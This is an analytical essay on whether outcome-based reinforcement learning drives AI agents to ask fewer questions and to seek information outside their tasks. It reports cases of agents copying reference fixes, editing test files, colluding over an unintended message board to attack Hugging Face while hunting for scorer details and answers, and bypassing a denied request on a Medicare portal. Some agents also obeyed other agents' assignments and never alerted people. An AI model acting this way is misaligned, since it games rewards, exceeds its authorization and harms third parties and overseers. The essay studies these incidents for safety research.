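CLARITI and *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* both show that reinforcement learning can improve how agents ask questions when the reward covers the questions themselves. In *HiL-Bench*, training a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward based on Ask-F1 improved both its questions and its success rate, including in domains it hadn't trained on. Neither result shows what the model would have learned if it had been rewarded only for final success.

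The closest evidence on outcome rewards comes from experiments by Zou and colleagues. Simulated users and patients answered the agents' questions, but the questions didn't become more informative. A responsive user therefore isn't enough if the agent uses the answers poorly.

The agents in *CONTRA* missed many questions they should have asked, which is consistent with reinforcement learning in which nobody was there to answer. But a model could also have learned to ask rarely from example trajectories that contained no questions. There are no counts of questions from before and after reinforcement learning to distinguish these explanations.

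The missing experiment would train one model on the same vague tasks with no user, with a user it can question without penalty, and with a user whose time carries a small reward penalty. Without the penalty, the model would probably ask more questions than a real person would tolerate, because needless questions wouldn't lower its reward. The penalty would limit this but, like a penalty on searches, could also discourage useful questions.

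### How often Claude Code asks

A 2026 Anthropic study measured how often Claude asked real users for clarification, and covers 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, according to figure captions reproduced by MarketNews. The software company Cosmic reports on its blog that, on the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on simple ones.

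These rates are per turn, so they can't be compared directly with the 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the office tasks, which is a share of sessions. If each turn had an independent 16.4% chance of containing a question, about 83% of ten-turn sessions would include at least one.

The increase with complexity is consistent with an agent that asks when it is unsure, but longer or vaguer requests could also produce it without much judgement by the agent. The reasons for stopping are more informative. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that 35% of the stops offered the user a choice between approaches, 21% sought diagnostic information and 13% clarified a vague request. A choice between approaches often depends on the user's preferences, which the agent can't always learn from the code. Some of the diagnostic questions may have asked for logs or error messages that the agent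 could have produced itself, but the published shares don't show how many.

Darwin AI also reports that Anthropic trains Claude to stop and ask when it is uncertain. Claude Code's questions therefore can't be attributed to rewards for final success, and it might ask far fewer without that training.

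## Reported cases of agents seeking information outside their task

An agent that is stuck and has nobody to ask may look for help outside its task. In at least two cases reported in 2026, agents doing this entered other organizations' systems without permission. The cases raise the question of whether training for final success encourages such searches.

### Three kinds of excess

An agent can gather three kinds of information beyond its task, shown here for the SymPy bug.

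| Kind of information | Example | Possible effect on the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant but permitted material | The project's licence file | None, apart from the turn it uses |
| Information about how the work is graded | The hidden tests for `kernS` | Large |
| Material the agent has no permission to see | Another user's private files | Depends on the contents |

The kinds can overlap. If the developers told the agent to stay away from the hidden tests, opening them also breaks a rule. Comparing what the agent opened with the gold context doesn't separate the kinds, because neither the licence file nor the hidden tests are on the annotators' list, and opening either lowers precision in the same way.

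An agent can also lack permission to see information that its task requires. In a technical report from August 2026, OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online. The agent had no internet access, which unintentionally made the task effectively impossible. It tried to get around the restriction and failed. Because the task required those files, the agent's search was excessive only in that it lacked permission.

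### Why a final score can favour shortcuts

Du and colleagues measured how often coding agents took shortcuts before the team added defences against them.

| Behaviour | Rate before the defences |
| --- | --- |
| Reading the repository's history | 4.6% to 20.5% |
| Editing test files | 2.4% to 19.4% |
| Downloading the reference fix | 1.9% |

Reading the repository history and downloading the reference fix can both show the agent the answer, while editing a test file gathers no information. The rate for repository history may overstate cheating, because developers also read a project's history to learn why the code looks as it does. Downloading the reference fix has fewer innocent explanations, although an agent might do it by accident when it installs a newer version of the software. These rates are evidence that agents seek information outside their task, but not that this increases during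 training, because Du and colleagues report no trend.

The verifier checks only the final code, so a copied fix earns the same reward as one the agent worked out itself. How strongly training favours copying depends on how often the agent succeeds without it. Suppose an agent copies the fix in 5% of its attempts and passes the tests in 90% of those. The earlier formula then gives these results.

| Success rate without copying | Average push toward copying, per attempt |
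| --- | --- |
| 85% | 0.007 |
| 20% | 0.08 |
| 0% | 0.21 |

Training therefore favours copying most strongly on tasks that the agent can't solve honestly. One example is the SWE-bench task whose tests require a function name that isn't in the issue. If the agent stops and reports the problem in seven of eight attempts at such a task, and copies the fix in the eighth, the copy gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each honest report gets −0.38.

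A faulty grader has no such effect if it passes every attempt. In about 2.5% of the tasks Du and colleagues inspected, the grader itself applied the reference fix. All eight attempts at such a task would normally pass, so the agent learns nothing from training on it.

OpenAI found that an agent in one of its own training runs had copied a software library it was supposed to recreate without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a positive reward. OpenAI also reviewed the training runs behind the models that later attacked the company Hugging Face, and found that cheating became more common during those runs. OpenAI says most cheating of this kind involves finding answers on public websites or in version history.

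In one of the runs, agents also increasingly probed parts of their environment outside the task, especially when the expected tools were missing or broken. This is evidence that one kind of information gathering increased, though again there was no control run. OpenAI acknowledges that developers sometimes want agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to say what counts as cheating.

### The Hugging Face incident

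Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main one in the incident was an internal research model.

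METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. It reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

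METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers. The agents already had a way to work out the flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find clues about this check in records of other agents' attempts, which they thought Hugging Face might hold.

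OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents believed it did, so they thought they needed to search for information about it. They could have received a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

Other accounts emphasize the search for answers more. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also says they tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's classification of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour suggests most were pursuing both aims.

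| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the classification allowed only one main reason per agent, that reason was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. These figures are approximate because a language model assigned the labels from the agents' transcripts and METR didn't have time to check them closely. METR also found the two leading reasons hard to tell apart, because an agent could want a record of another attempt for something other than its solution.

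Each agent's task covered only the program it had to attack, and its instructions told it to use only the specified weakness. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were going beyond these limits. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and METR found no agent that believed the out-of-scope attack was an intended part of its task. A few agents held back, including one that called the activity malicious and decided not to join.

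The agents obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. They don't seem to have learned anything useful about the scorer, and METR gives this as one reason activity later fell.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was researching public medical spending. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the incident happened during a training exercise. Australian officials said the portal denied a request from the agent, which then found a way around the restriction.

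The agent was allowed to use the public part of the portal, where anyone can download summary statistics, but it did not have permission to open the restricted files. It also used three other Australian government websites, but officials said it accessed only public information there and was authorized to do so.

OpenAI said that its models "attempted to look up answers" and took actions that the company did not intend. This is consistent with an agent trying to find a spending figure, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it was interested in patients or in how OpenAI would grade its answer. But the statement is a short summary by the company responsible, so it is weaker evidence of the agent's purpose than the reasoning METR could examine in the Hugging Face case.

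Some facts are also in dispute. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it also wrote files to an internal server, a claim investigators were still examining in late September. If he is right, the agent did more than look something up, although it could have written the files to help find the figure. Both sides said there was no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

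If the agent's answer was correct, an outcome reward would have reinforced bypassing the restriction along with the rest of the attempt. A reward based only on whether the final figure is right gives an agent no reason to treat a refusal differently from a broken link.

### Which explanation fits

Nearly all of the 100 agents in the Hugging Face case showed an interest in the scorer, so the pursuit of reward explains much of what they looked for. It doesn't fully explain why some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Many believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

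OpenAI suggests another reason for this cooperation. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they carried the habit over to unofficial channels. If so, past rewards can strengthen a behaviour that doesn't improve an agent's score in a later test.

A habit of exploring broadly may also have contributed. METR found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and were just looking for something interesting. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

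But the agents explored much more on some tasks than on others. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model in OpenAI's tests had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. An agent with a general drive to gather information should also explore when its task is solvable. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because an agent that solves its task stops and has less time to explore.

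Longer attempts could also increase exploration even if the agent is no more inclined to explore. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they were allowed more reasoning. If an agent had a 2% chance of finding the board in every 100 turns, it would have about an 18% chance of finding it over 1,000 turns.

Ambiguous instructions explain the milder cases better than the attack on Hugging Face. A coding agent that can see a repository's history may have no reason to think it is off limits. In ExploitGym, the agents knew they were going beyond their task, although some may have treated messages from other agents as new instructions. For 25 of the 100 agents in METR's sample, an assignment from another agent was one of their reasons.

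Clearer instructions might still have prevented much of the behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the harness and system prompt of OpenAI's public products could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. That prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds, but OpenAI changed the prompt and harness together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

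Faulty test environments explain when agents went out of bounds better than why they did. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to attack through the specified weakness. An agent with an impossible task could say so and stop, but an outcome reward gives that honest report the same zero as any other failure. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered telling a person about the hacking or cheating, and none of those agents did.

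The agents in the Hugging Face case most plausibly searched outside their tasks because the tasks were faulty and gave them no legitimate way to succeed, and because training had sometimes rewarded them for looking elsewhere when they were stuck. There is much less evidence that they sought information for its own sake, since most of their searching was related to the score they were trying to get.

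### Why these cases give neither a base rate nor a cause

People report incidents because something went wrong, so a collection of incidents leaves out the attempts in which agents stayed within their limits. The Medicare reports, for example, don't include the number of similar research tasks that agents completed without trouble.

The figures from Hugging Face don't give a reliable rate either. The 700 attackers were more than half of the 1,200 agents that used the message board, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, the attackers were 3.5% of the total. Even that share wouldn't predict what happens in ordinary use, because many of these agents had impossible tasks, long time limits and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The 700 agents also didn't decide independently. One agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others, so the incident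 is closer to one observation than to 700 for estimating a rate.

The rates from Du and colleagues are more useful because they don't depend on anyone noticing an incident. But the rate for reading repository history varies more than fourfold, so even this behaviour has no single base rate.

It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed. The Decoder reported that METR had called for investigations into whether particular training runs reinforce this kind of behaviour, but METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident did not cover training. OpenAI's review did, and it found that cheating and probing had increased. The research model had also trained while agents had an unintended message board and internet access, so it could have learned to use both.

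This is good evidence that training contributed, but OpenAI chose these runs because their models had already misbehaved. Cheating might have increased just as much in runs whose models never caused an incident. The models could also have learned some of the behaviour from pretraining text.

Researchers could repeat the earlier test for an information-gathering drive, using solvable and impossible versions of the same tasks in a sealed environment with the same time limit. If the model went out of bounds more often after reinforcement learning than before, but only on the impossible tasks, training would have taught it what to do when stuck.
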